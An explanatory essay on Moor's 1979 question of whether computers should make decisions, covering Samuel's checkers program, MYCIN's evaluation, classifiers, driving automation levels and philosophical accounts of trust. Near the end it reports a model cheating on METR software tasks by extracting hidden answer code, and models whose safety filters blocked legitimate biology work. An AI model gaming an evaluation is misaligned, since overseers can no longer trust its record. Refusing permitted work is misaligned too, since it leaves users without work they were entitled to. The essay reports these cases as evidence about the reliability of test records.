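# Should We Trust Decisions Made by Computers? Moor's 1979 Question, Automated Vehicles and Learned Classifiers

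## What did James Moor ask in 1979, and do computers make decisions at all?

People now leave many decisions to computers, such as which loan applications to refuse, which medical scans need a doctor's attention first, and when a car should brake. Philosophers were asking whether this is wise before most of these uses existed. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), James Moor considered whether computers might become "full-fledged decision makers" on matters of human welfare, and not only aids to calculation or consultation. In *Philosophy of Computer Science* (2005), William Rapaport described a university course in which he asked students more bluntly, "Should we trust decisions made by computers?"

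Moor thought this was a practical matter. "To delegate decision making power is to delegate control," he wrote, and he noted that computers already played a part in decisions about whether to launch nuclear missiles. He also thought the word "decision" mattered, because people who refuse to apply it to computers tend to underestimate how much control they are giving away.

Moor concluded that people should let a computer decide only where evidence has shown it to be competent and where using it serves their goals and values better than a human decision maker would. He held that people remain responsible for asking whether each delegation is justified, and that computers should never decide what those basic goals and values are. Deborah Johnson, in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025), doubts that anyone could carry out this prohibition.

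### Moor and the computers of 1979

Moor trained in mathematics and then philosophy, and received his doctorate in the history and philosophy of science from Indiana University in 1972. He joined Dartmouth College the same year and stayed for the rest of his career, teaching logic and an often oversubscribed course on philosophy and computers. According to the college's obituary, *Remembering James Moor, Trailblazing Scholar in the Philosophy of Computing*, his essay *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985) established him at the forefront of computer ethics. The essay defined the young field and identified its subject as the gaps in policy that open when computers make new actions possible. Moor edited the journal *Minds and Machines* from 2001 to 2010 and died in September 2024, aged 82.

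The computers Moor discussed in 1979 were expert at a few narrow tasks and poor at almost everything else. DENDRAL worked out molecular structures from mass spectrometer readings. It matched the best human performance for certain families of molecules, but Moor reported that it performed at the level of a novice or worse in most of chemistry. MYCIN, a medical program, applied more than 200 hand-written rules to advise physicians on drugs for bacterial infections. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. Moor judged that no computer came anywhere near the general intelligence of an average person, and he regarded it as unknown whether one ever would.

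### Two senses of "making a decision"

Asking which decisions computers should make assumes that they make decisions at all, and someone might object that they do not. Moor begins his answer by distinguishing two senses of making a decision. In the narrow sense, it is just selecting a course of action. Someone who picks a card during a card trick has made a decision in this sense, however little thought went into it. In the broad sense, making a decision also includes investigating and evaluating the possible courses of action before selecting one.

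Given this distinction, a sceptic can grant that a computer decides in the narrow sense, since a tossed coin can also settle a question, and still deny that a computer investigates or evaluates anything. Moor suspected that people find this denial appealing because they picture the computer as a machine for arithmetic. In 1985 he argued that the arithmetical description is correct but is only one of many. A computer's states can represent anything, including positions in a game or symptoms of a disease, and the operations on those states can amount to an analysis of the game or the disease.

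Programmers say that a program "decides" whether two strings of characters match, but Moor conceded that a sceptic could dismiss this as jargon. He therefore took his example from a board game, where the broad sense plainly fits.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher, spent years of his spare time on a program that played checkers (draughts) and improved with practice. He described it in 1959 in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. No known procedure guaranteed a win or a draw. Samuel estimated that exploring the whole game would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> choices of move, which would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries even at three choices per billionth of a second. The program therefore had to choose moves without calculating how the game would end.

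The program first looked ahead from the current position, generating every legal move, then every reply to each, and so on, usually to a depth of at least three single moves. If a capture was pending at that point, it searched further, because a score taken in the middle of an exchange of pieces would be misleading.

It then scored the positions at the ends of these lines of play, using a weighted sum (Samuel and Moor call it a polynomial):

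score = P + w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>16</sub>x<sub>16</sub>

P stands for the advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. Each x measures one side's lead on a feature of the board, such as freedom to move. Each w is a weight whose size reflects the feature's importance and whose sign shows whether the feature helps or harms.

The program chose a move by working backwards from the scores, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. Suppose that one move allows replies leading to scores of +20 and −7, and another allows replies leading to +4 and +3. The first move could lead to the highest score, but a competent opponent would answer it with the reply worth −7. The program therefore counts the first move as −7 and the second as +3, and plays the second.

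Samuel mainly wanted to find out how the weights could improve without a person setting them. He had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same scoring formula for a whole game, while Alpha revised its own after each move by comparing the score it had given a position one turn earlier with the score that the look-ahead now produced. If the new score was higher, the earlier one had been too pessimistic, so Alpha gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour, and if it was lower, Alpha gave them less. The program used 16 of its 38 features at a time, returning those that proved uninformative to a reserve list and replacing them with others. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. After Alpha had lost a certain number of games, usually three, the program changed Alpha's weights drastically, in case it had settled on a formula that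 small changes could not improve.

Over the first 28 games, the program's play improved from "extremely poor" to what people described as better than average, although Samuel called the learning erratic. He then changed the procedure, partly to stop new features from dominating the formula on little evidence. In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. Some of the fall in losses came from changes in how often Beta took over Alpha's formula, including a programming error, so the two series are not strictly comparable.

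Moor called this "a paradigm of decision making". The computer identifies its available moves, evaluates them and selects one based on the evaluation. He argued that it still makes a decision when it uses a formula, since a person could choose moves with the same formula, only much more slowly.

Moor also wrote that the program had beaten a champion, which somewhat overstates its strength. It did win a game against one of the best American players of the day, but in a follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel still described it as "unable to outplay checker masters". Moor's argument still holds, because weak players make decisions too. How well a computer decides is a separate question, and Moor wanted evidence from a long record of play before answering it.

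Samuel set the program's goal himself by fixing the sign of the piece advantage by hand, and the program learned how to pursue that goal. He remarked that reversing the sign would produce a program that learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

### Consciousness, and who really decides

Moor also rejected the objection that deciding has to be conscious. He argued that awareness cannot be an essential part of deciding, because people's awareness of their own decisions ranges from full to none. People choose food and clothes without knowing why, and advertisers spend money to find out. A driver in heavy traffic can make a series of complex decisions while thinking about something else, and may never notice making them.

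I think the argument may not fully satisfy a determined critic, because the distracted driver is still conscious and could turn attention back to the road at any moment.

Moor's examples show that a particular decision can happen without awareness, but not that something which is never aware of anything can decide. Anyone who makes this objection still has to explain what consciousness adds to the checkers case, where investigation, evaluation and selection all happen without it.

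Another objection is that only people make decisions, and that they use computers to do it. Moor replied that this confuses the ability to make decisions with the power to make them. Power comes from being in the right position and having the authority. Many people may have the ability to make a United States president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. Voters in this sense use the president to make decisions, yet the president is still a decision maker. People can likewise give a computer the power to decide, and their using it does not show that only they are deciding.

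The reply leaves open who should be held responsible for the result. Moor held that computers cause things to happen through their decisions but bear no legal or moral responsibility for them. Rapaport's University at Buffalo course reading list, *Computer Ethics*, places Moor's article beside "People Are Responsible, Computers Are Not", an essay by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn. A reader who uses Moor's definition of a decision can accept that title and still say that computers decide.

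Moor limited his claims to ordinary electronic and mechanical devices. He expressly excluded any computer that would count as a person, because it would raise questions of civil rights that he wanted to keep separate. The computers he discussed might be very good at particular kinds of decisions, but they would lack, among other things, a person's variety of abilities.

### Two modern cases: classifiers and automated vehicles

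A learned classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories by a rule fitted to examples rather than written by hand. Suppose a hospital wants to sort chest scans by whether the patient has a certain infection. Staff gather several thousand old scans and label each one with the diagnosis that later tests confirmed. The program starts with a formula whose weights are more or less arbitrary and computes a score for every scan. A training procedure compares the scores with the labels, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Developers then test the finished formula on labelled scans that they kept out of training.

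A classifier of this kind clearly resembles Samuel's program, but it learns from answers that people supply, while his program learned from its own games. Many classifiers today are also neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units with adjustable weights. Samuel knew of the neural-net approach but didn't pursue it because he thought it was a long way from practical use.

A classifier usually produces a score, which still has to be turned into a decision. An ethicist interviewed in Discover's *This Expert Is Looking to Solve the Technology Ethics Equation* imagines a system that reports "86 percent confidence" that a patient has COVID-19. The simplest way to act on that score is to set a threshold and treat every patient who scores above it as infected. This patient would be isolated if the threshold were 80 percent but sent home if it were 90.

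Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for another. Suppose five patients have scores of 95, 86, 70, 40 and 10, and those scoring 95, 86 and 40 are infected. A threshold of 80 raises no false alarms but misses one infected patient. A threshold of 30 catches all three but wrongly flags the healthy patient who scored 70. Which result is better depends on how much harm a missed infection does compared with a needless isolation, and that can't be determined from the training data. In Moor's terms, the scoring is the evaluation and the threshold completes the selection. The computer decides in the broad sense when software acts on the threshold automatically, but not when a physician makes the decision by weighing the score along with everything else.

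Discussing automated vehicles requires a different distinction, between systems that help a driver and systems that replace one. The engineering body SAE International set out the standard vocabulary in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). Most disputes concern levels 2 to 4. The table follows SAE's summary chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

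| Level | Who is driving | What the person must do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, partial | The person | Supervise constantly, and steer, brake or accelerate as needed | Lane centring together with adaptive cruise control |
| 3, conditional | The system, under limited conditions | Take over when the system requests it | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4, high | The system, under limited conditions | Nothing while the system is engaged | Local driverless taxi |

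Level 2 is driver assistance. The car may steer and control its speed for long stretches, but the person remains the driver, even with both feet off the pedals. From level 3 upwards, engineers call the technology an automated driving system, which does all the driving while it is engaged. According to *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, at level 3 "you must be available to take over upon request", while at level 4 "you ride".

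The levels describe the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. They also describe roles rather than performance. SAE International notes that a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. This resembles Moor's distinction between power and ability. At level 2, the computer may be able to handle a stretch of road unaided, but nobody has given it the authority.

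The distinction matters to car buyers because NHTSA advises that even the highest level of automation available to consumers requires the driver's undivided attention. By contrast, *Levels of Automation* (2023), from San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, described the Waymo and Zoox robotaxis on the city's streets as run by automated driving systems that aim at level 4.

### Reliance and trust

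Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will perform as needed. On many philosophical accounts, trusting someone also means expecting goodwill or commitment from them, so that failure is a betrayal as well as a disappointment. The ethicist in the Discover interview describes a case that could involve both, in which the patient trusts the physician to act in the patient's best interest, while the physician depends on the system being as accurate as its manufacturer claims. Philosophers dispute whether a computer can be trusted in the fuller sense. Moor's case for letting computers decide requires only reliance, and it depends on what evidence would justify that reliance.

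## What would justify relying on a computer's decision?

Moor thought that people had to answer this question with evidence about performance, because how well a computer does an intellectual task is "essentially an empirical matter" that they cannot settle by reflecting on what computers are. He also claimed that people can gather this evidence, and that for most intellectual activities nobody yet knew whether computers would one day match or exceed human ability.

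Logic sets some limits in advance on what computers can decide. No program can solve the halting problem, which is to work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Moor didn't think this helped anyone choose between people and computers, since people seem to face the same limit. He expected computers to be better than people at deciding whether complicated programs would stop.

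Moor disagreed with both the enthusiasts and the critics of artificial intelligence. The prominent researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had declared in 1958 that machines already existed that could think, learn and create. They predicted that "in the visible future" these machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Moor admired what the field had achieved but saw no strong evidence for the prediction, because success at particular tasks did not show that computers would succeed at most others.

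The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), called further significant progress extremely unlikely. He cited the failure of early projects, which Moor found unpersuasive because the same could be said of any young science. Dreyfus's better argument was that people take in a situation as a whole and pick out what matters without any analysis they are aware of. Moor illustrated this with the sentence "Christopher Columbus had global recognition which no computer has ever had", whose puns a reader gets at once. He agreed that computers of the time were poor at this, but pointed out that the unconscious processes involved might consist of computable steps, which a computer might one day carry out.

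### Records, justifications and programs

Moor distinguished several kinds of evidence about a decision maker's competence. One is its record of correct and incorrect decisions. Another is the justifications it offers for particular decisions. People can also analyse the program itself to see how it works.

How much weight to give a record of past decisions, and how much to give justifications, depends on whether the standards for the decision are clear or fuzzy. Betting on horses has clear standards, because the horse either wins or doesn't. A bettor who routinely picks winners is competent even if he can't explain how, and good explanations don't help a bettor who keeps losing. Justifications matter here only if the record is missing or people have reason to distrust it.

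Standards are fuzzy when some decisions are hard to classify as correct or incorrect, as in Moor's examples of choosing a career and grading students' work. Nobody can count how many "correct" grades a professor has given, but a colleague can check the professor's reasons for individual grades. Most decisions have standards less clear than those for the horse race but clearer than those for grading.

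Moor thought that analyzing a computer's program was useful but, in principle, unnecessary. We usually judge other people competent without examining their internal workings, and he thought we could judge a computer the same way if it performed well enough. He also did not think a computer had to reach its decisions the way a person does. If computers ever exceeded human competence at something, he expected they would very likely do so on a different basis.

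He still advised developers to study their programs closely, partly because a program that performs well in general may contain hidden bugs. This advice is in some tension with his claim that a record can suffice, because a bug that matters only in rare circumstances may not show up even in a long record. Reading the program might be the only way to find such a bug before it does harm.

### How MYCIN justified its advice

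Moor used MYCIN to show that people could assess a computer even under fuzzy standards. Physicians often have to choose a drug for an infection before the laboratory has identified the bacteria, and experts disagree about some of these choices.

Each of MYCIN's rules paired a set of conditions with a conclusion to draw if they held. A simplified rule might read, "If the patient has meningitis and lives in crowded conditions, then there is some evidence for meningococcal infection." The program worked backwards from possible conclusions. To find out whether a particular organism was present, it looked for rules with conclusions about that organism, then prompted the physician for any facts it needed to apply them. Once it had a list of likely organisms, it prompted the physician for factors such as allergies and kidney function and recommended a treatment.

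MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules. A physician could ask why the program needed a piece of information, or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would display the relevant rules in English. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, this feature grew out of a debugging command Edward Shortliffe had added, which displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The project's members realised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to physicians. In Moor's view, the explanations let a physician check MYCIN's competence without knowing its overall record.

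The check had limits, because a rule did not explain why it was true. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that rules like MYCIN's did not distinguish between causes, correlations and coincidences. "Streptomycin can cause deafness" would take the same form as a chance finding that left-handed patients at one hospital had more *E. coli* infections. A physician who saw the rule could follow the program's reasoning but needed independent medical knowledge to judge whether to trust the rule.

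### Testing MYCIN against specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reported a test on meningitis that was more careful than the preliminary one Moor cited. An earlier study of bloodstream infections had been hard to interpret, partly because the experts knew which advice came from the computer, which might have biased them.

A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten diagnostically difficult cases from hospital records. Five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case, and MYCIN received its information from the same summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one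 of the prescribers was a computer.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists, on average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
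| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the most acceptable ratings, 52, while the best of the five specialists received 50. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers differed from one another, but it did not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. The safest reading is that MYCIN performed about as well as they did on these cases.

Ten cases are also very few, as Yu and colleagues acknowledged. MYCIN's treatment covered the treatable organism every time, but a program that failed in one case out of four would have about a 6% chance of no failures in ten cases (0.75<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.056). The researchers wrote that testing on several hundred other cases had confirmed the program's competence, although that testing did not have the same blinded design.

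The study also shows that clear and fuzzy standards can apply to the same decision. Once the laboratory has identified the organism, it is fairly clear whether a drug works against it. By that standard the treatment patients actually received was perfect, but their physicians had achieved this by prescribing several drugs at once. In six of the ten cases they gave two or three antimicrobials where one or none would have been enough. Extra drugs reduce the risk of missing an organism but increase the risk of side effects, and specialists disagree about the right balance. In one case, four evaluators prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

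This makes it harder to follow Moor's account, which suggests assessing competence first and values afterwards. An evaluator who calls a prescription acceptable has already judged how much toxicity is worth risking to avoid a missed infection. Johnson objects more generally that values are intertwined with computer decision making, and MYCIN's ratings seem to be an example.

### Why competence was not enough

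MYCIN never entered routine use. Its builders had planned to test it on hospital wards but stopped developing its knowledge of infectious disease in 1978. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives several reasons, including a lack of funding and the departure of two medical colleagues. The builders also expected physicians to reject MYCIN, mainly for mundane reasons. A consultation could take 30 minutes, or even an hour when the computer was busy, and the physician had to type in laboratory results that were already on other Stanford computers. Most physicians also seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, although the builders had evidence that physicians often chose badly.

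A program can therefore give good advice and still be a poor thing to rely on in a particular hospital. Moor's account allows for this, because he thought that whenever a computer decides, people should ask what its competence is and how anyone has demonstrated it. They should also ask why, given our basic goals and values, it is better to use a computer than a person in that situation.

Moor illustrated the first question with a company whose spokesman announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when it has only identified the 20% of employees with the least seniority. The computer may have done that flawlessly, but someone decided that the company should cut jobs, how many, and by what criterion. Attributing these choices to the computer gives them an authority that nobody has tested. Moor thought the computer's own users could be misled by this as easily as the public.

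For the second question, Moor considered and rejected some simple rules that might settle the matter in advance. One was that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. He accepted that people value making their own choices, and that a computer telling them which shoe to put on first would make their lives worse even if it chose competently. But if a computer could make certain medical decisions far better than people could, and using it would save many lives, he thought there was a powerful moral argument for letting it decide, even if people would rather decide themselves.

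Another rule was that computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently. Moor replied that some work, such as certain factory jobs or long space journeys, is so boring or dangerous that accepting somewhat worse decisions might be better than having people do it. He rejected a third rule, about people's power to override computers, on similar grounds.

On the remaining, instrumental view, people should let a computer decide when doing so better promotes their goals and values. Justifying this requires evidence about the consequences of using the computer as well as its competence. Using MYCIN, for example, would have taken an hour of a physician's time, and a blinded comparison of prescriptions could not show whether the advice was worth that hour.

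Both of Moor's counterexamples are incomplete, however. In the medical case, a patient might claim a right to decide about their own treatment, and someone who believes in that right won't accept better results as enough reason to override it. The case is more persuasive if the computer replaces the physician's judgement and the patient can still refuse. In the factory case, the workers escape boredom, but customers may suffer from the worse decisions. The instrumental view requires someone to compare these effects, but it provides no method for weighing one group's interests against another's.

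Moor also worried that nobody would ask the questions. He thought economic incentives in particular would strongly pressure people not to investigate, and he described the responsibility to investigate as one that continues after the computer goes into use.

### Simple formulas and expert judgement

Long before 1979, researchers were gathering the evidence Moor wanted for decisions based on predictions about people. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of making such predictions. In the clinical method, an expert looks over the information about a person and forms a judgement. In the statistical method, someone enters the information into a formula or table. Aegisdottir (2006) gives the example of suicide risk, which a psychologist can judge from an impression of the client or calculate from established relationships between clients' characteristics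 and suicide.

Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, and in all but one the statistical method did at least as well as the experts, according to the conclusion reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The result held up as the number of studies grew. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to a summary of the same research in Pollock's notes, no more than 5% of 136 studies favoured the clinician.

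The formulas were mostly simple, and many were weighted sums like the one in Samuel's checkers program. They had the advantage of always giving the same answer for the same information, which an expert may not do. People are often good at collecting information but less good at combining it.

These findings support Moor's view that competence doesn't require anything like human understanding. They also count against treating an expert's untested judgement as the safe default. But a formula that predicts well still depends on people to choose what to predict and often to collect the information. The clinician in such a comparison may have interviewed the patient whose answers go into the formula. And in roughly half to two-thirds of the studies, the formula had no substantial advantage, so the choice between formula and expert might reasonably depend on cost or on whether the person affected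 wants to talk to someone.

### How Moor's open question stands in late 2026

Computers now match people on many more tasks than they did in 1979, and medical diagnosis allows a fairly direct comparison with MYCIN.

In April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues published a study in *Science* that included 76 real emergency department cases. They tested o1-preview, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, against attending physicians, and other physicians rated the diagnoses blind. At initial triage, the model gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

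The comparison shares a limitation with the MYCIN study, because the model worked only from text. Science Media Centre Spain's *An advanced AI model outperforms medical diagnosis* notes this limitation, which matters because a physician on duty can also see and examine the patient. Brodeur and colleagues called for trials in which physicians use such systems with current patients, a step MYCIN's builders never took. The model was well behind the newest ones by the time the results appeared, so the figures may understate what current systems can do on the same cases.

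Results on long office tasks are much worse. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test that places AI models in simulated workplaces across 11 fields and gives them up to eight hours per task. One finance task, about the purchase of a snack company, requires the model to find the relevant facts among about 2,000 files. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model completed 12% of the work and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Some models lost points because their safety filters blocked work in fields such as biology. The 12% is a completion rate, so it doesn't show how often a human expert would succeed under the same conditions.

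Today's models handle far more kinds of tasks than DENDRAL did, but their competence is still so uneven that success on one task is weak evidence of how well they will do on another, even when both look like ordinary professional work.

### From a past record to new conditions

Any inference from a computer's record assumes that new cases will be sufficiently like the old ones. That assumption failed for MYCIN within five years of its builders' last update, because a new generation of antibiotics had changed the best treatment for several common infections. The program still applied its rules as well as it had in 1979, and its test results were still accurate, but they no longer justified following its advice.

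A change in the task can matter as much as a change in the world. In 2025, OpenAI introduced GDPval, in which experts blindly compared work by AI models with work by professionals in 44 occupations. The best model nearly matched the professionals, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. But GDPval's prompts supplied the necessary background, while in GDPx the models have to find it themselves. The two tests differ in other ways too, so we can't tell how much of the gap between near parity on GDPval and 12% on GDPx comes from that change. Still, the gap suggests that an employer should hesitate to infer from GDPval that a model can do a whole job.

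The same model can perform very differently on the same test depending on its supporting software. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, when it ran inside software that suited it. With neutral software it scored 62.7%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Each score is a record of the model together with its software, so anyone who plans to use the model with different software needs to test that combination.

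Records are also easiest to compile for decisions with what Moor calls clear standards, so the records that exist are biased towards them. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests of AI favour clear-cut tasks because a machine can mark them as passed or failed, and that they therefore overstate performance on messier real work. A long record on such tasks is little evidence of how well a computer makes decisions with fuzzy standards, including many that people find hardest to delegate.

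Sometimes the record is unreliable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting such an attempt as a success would credit the model with a competence it hadn't shown. Moor's account gives more weight to other evidence in this case, because he said that justifications become important when people don't trust the record. METR's evaluators needed to look at how the model had reached its answers, because the final scores alone would have misled them.

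Moor's comparison with judging other people is weaker here than he acknowledged. When a physician handles 20 varied cases well, we also know that she went to medical school and shares our ordinary understanding of the world, which helps us predict how she'll handle the next one. A program with the same 20 successes may fail in ways that no physician would. Its record has to cover more of the conditions it will meet, because we have less other evidence about how it will behave.

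Moor wanted the checkers program to play many different opponents before anyone called it competent. He also held that people have a continuing responsibility to ask about a computer's competence, which implies testing it again when circumstances change. Such testing works well for checkers, and reasonably well for prescriptions, because new cases keep arriving and people can learn the outcomes. It works badly for the missile systems Moor mentioned, because nobody can observe how a system that warns of nuclear attack performs in a real attack until one happens, even if it has gone decades without a false alarm. Its operators have to rely on simulations, which contain only the kinds of attack that somebody thought to include.

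## Do people trust computers as far as they should?

Testing a computer's competence only helps if people act on the results. People who rely on a computer more than its record justifies will act on mistakes they might have caught, and people who ignore a competent one will make worse decisions than necessary. Many philosophers would object to calling either an error of trust, because they think people can't trust a computer at all.

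### Trust and mere reliance

The modern debate about trust began in 1986 with Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust*. Baier argued that trusting someone means depending on their good will. People can also depend on someone's habits, fears or self-interest, but she counted this as mere reliance. Her example was Kant, whose neighbours could use his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have felt disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down or betrayed them.

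People can keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. Baier describes shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food at their local shop. They may have no choice but to keep buying there, so they count on the new security guards to deter poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. They may also trust the shopkeeper to want them unharmed, since people often both trust and rely on the same person.

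Later philosophers doubted that good will is what distinguishes trust from reliance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* points out, people seem to trust strangers without assuming any good will, and a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. Katherine Hawley suggested that trusting someone means believing they have made a commitment and relying on them to keep it. Karen Jones suggested that a trustworthy person treats being counted on as a reason to act. All these accounts require the trusted party to be able to make commitments or respond to people's needs, and an ordinary computer doesn't seem able to do either.

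Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applied this line of thought to artificial intelligence. He was responding to a European Commission expert group that wanted people to be able to trust AI technology itself as well as the people and organisations behind it. Ryan accepted that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to its failures. But he argued that it cannot betray anyone, because it has no feelings towards its users and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does.

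Some philosophers treat trust as only a prediction that someone will perform, so on their view people can trust AI. Ryan replied that this is reliance rather than trust. He borrowed Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and plan around it, but if they know his motive, they have no reason to call him trustworthy.

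Ryan also discusses a case from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines riding in a driverless car with a robot chauffeur, "Johnny-Bot". Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital, but the robot will not drive through a red light. Tavani says he would feel let down, but he concedes it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its programming left it no alternative.

Part of this dispute is about words. An engineer who says she trusts a bridge usually means she expects it to hold, and nobody takes her to mean that the bridge cares about her. Ryan's more practical worry is that calling AI trustworthy will shift responsibility away from the companies that build and use it. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) warns of the same danger. But the word alone doesn't have this effect, because people can call a bridge trustworthy and still sue the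 builder when it collapses. The danger is greater with AI because a company can plausibly say its system "decided", which nobody would say of a bridge. *Keep Trusting* defends the phrase "trustworthy AI" as a way to refer to the ethically relevant aspects of how people design and use these systems, which keeps attention on people.

### Trusting a rope

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen defends a kind of trust that people can have in objects. A climber who trusts a rope relies on it and has stopped wondering whether it will hold. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground but doesn't trust it, and so tests each foothold first. On a pavement, the same person trusts the ground and walks without thinking about it.

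Nguyen calls this kind of trust an unquestioning attitude. It is a general disposition not to question something, so it comes in degrees and can survive occasional doubt. The idea applies easily to computers. Someone who trusts an online calendar in this sense goes to the events it lists without wondering whether the times are right.

Nguyen also thinks it makes sense to feel betrayed by an object. When people say that their memory or their shaking hands betrayed them, they mean that something they had treated as part of themselves stopped working, not that it had bad intentions. Nguyen suggests that people similarly use trust to make outside things part of their own thinking and acting, so they feel more than disappointment when one fails.

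Nguyen offers this as an addition to accounts like Baier's, not a replacement for them. His description of what happens when people stop checking is compatible with her description of what they expect from one another. Nguyen's sense of trust is probably more useful for computers, because a user can stop checking a program without believing that it has good will or any other motive.

### Trusting the people behind the machine

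People who trust a computer may instead be trusting whoever made it or runs it. Nickel, in *Trust in engineering*, argues that people rely on technology directly and trust engineers indirectly, because the engineers "stand behind" what they build. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that AI is part of a wider system of people and technology, and that making this system more trustworthy is the better way to increase trust in the AI.

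Buechner (2013), in *Trust and Ecological Rationality in a Computing Context*, describes a model of trust that he developed with Tavani. It depends on the difference between predicting that someone will do something (a predictive expectation) and holding them responsible for doing it (a normative expectation). Resentment is appropriate if they fail to meet a normative expectation without an excuse. People can have either kind of expectation without the other. For example, a patient may hold a hospital responsible for testing its diagnostic software while suspecting that it hasn't.

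Buechner and Tavani extend their model to networks of people and artificial agents, using the auction site eBay as an example. Ryan objects that buyers trust eBay, or the people who work there, to deal with fraud, and only rely on the software to work. He seems right about who deserves resentment when something goes wrong, but it doesn't follow that confidence in the company can replace evidence about the software.

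Nguyen explains why with the example of an old climbing rope. The manufacturer may be honest, but a climber still has to ask whether this rope is safe after years of wear. He adds that some machine-learning systems have gone beyond what their creators can understand or control, so even a well-meaning maker may be unable to vouch for them.

Rapaport's question to his students, "Should we trust decisions made by computers?", could therefore be about the machine or about the people behind it, and each version needs different evidence. Suppose a hospital is considering buying a program that reads chest scans. The hospital can test the program's reliability by running it on its own past scans and comparing the results with the confirmed diagnoses. That test won't show whether the manufacturer will report a fault it finds next year or warn the hospital before an update changes how the program works.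 To judge that, the hospital has to look at the manufacturer's past conduct, its contract and its incentives.

The distinction also affects how to interpret disagreement. Ryan quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who expects competent people with the same evidence to reach similar judgements about reliability, but doesn't expect them to agree about whom to trust. If two doctors have seen the same test results and disagree widely about how often the program is right, at least one has probably misread the results, but they could disagree about whether to trust the manufacturer without either being mistaken.

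### How much reliance is too much?

Reliance is calibrated when it matches how well the computer performs in the circumstances. People who study automation call too much reliance misuse and too little reliance disuse. Someone can misuse a computer in this sense just by failing to check it, without any bad intentions.

A person who accepts 95% of the advice from a system that is right 80% of the time might seem to be relying on it too much. Suppose a program labels 100 insurance claims as honest or fraudulent and gets 80 right. A clerk accepts 95 of the labels and reverses the other five. Even if all five reversals are correct, she has accepted 15 wrong labels. If she has no idea which labels are wrong, she will accept, on average, 19 of the 20 wrong labels.

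The table compares her with clerks who use the same program differently. Since there are only two labels, reversing one always changes whether it is correct.

| How the clerk uses the program | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Correct decisions, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts every label | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Accepts 95, reversing five at random | 76 | 19 | 77 |
| Accepts 80, reversing 20 at random | 64 | 16 | 68 |
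| Accepts 95, reversing five wrong ones | 80 | 15 | 85 |
| Accepts 90, reversing eight wrong ones and two right ones | 78 | 12 | 86 |

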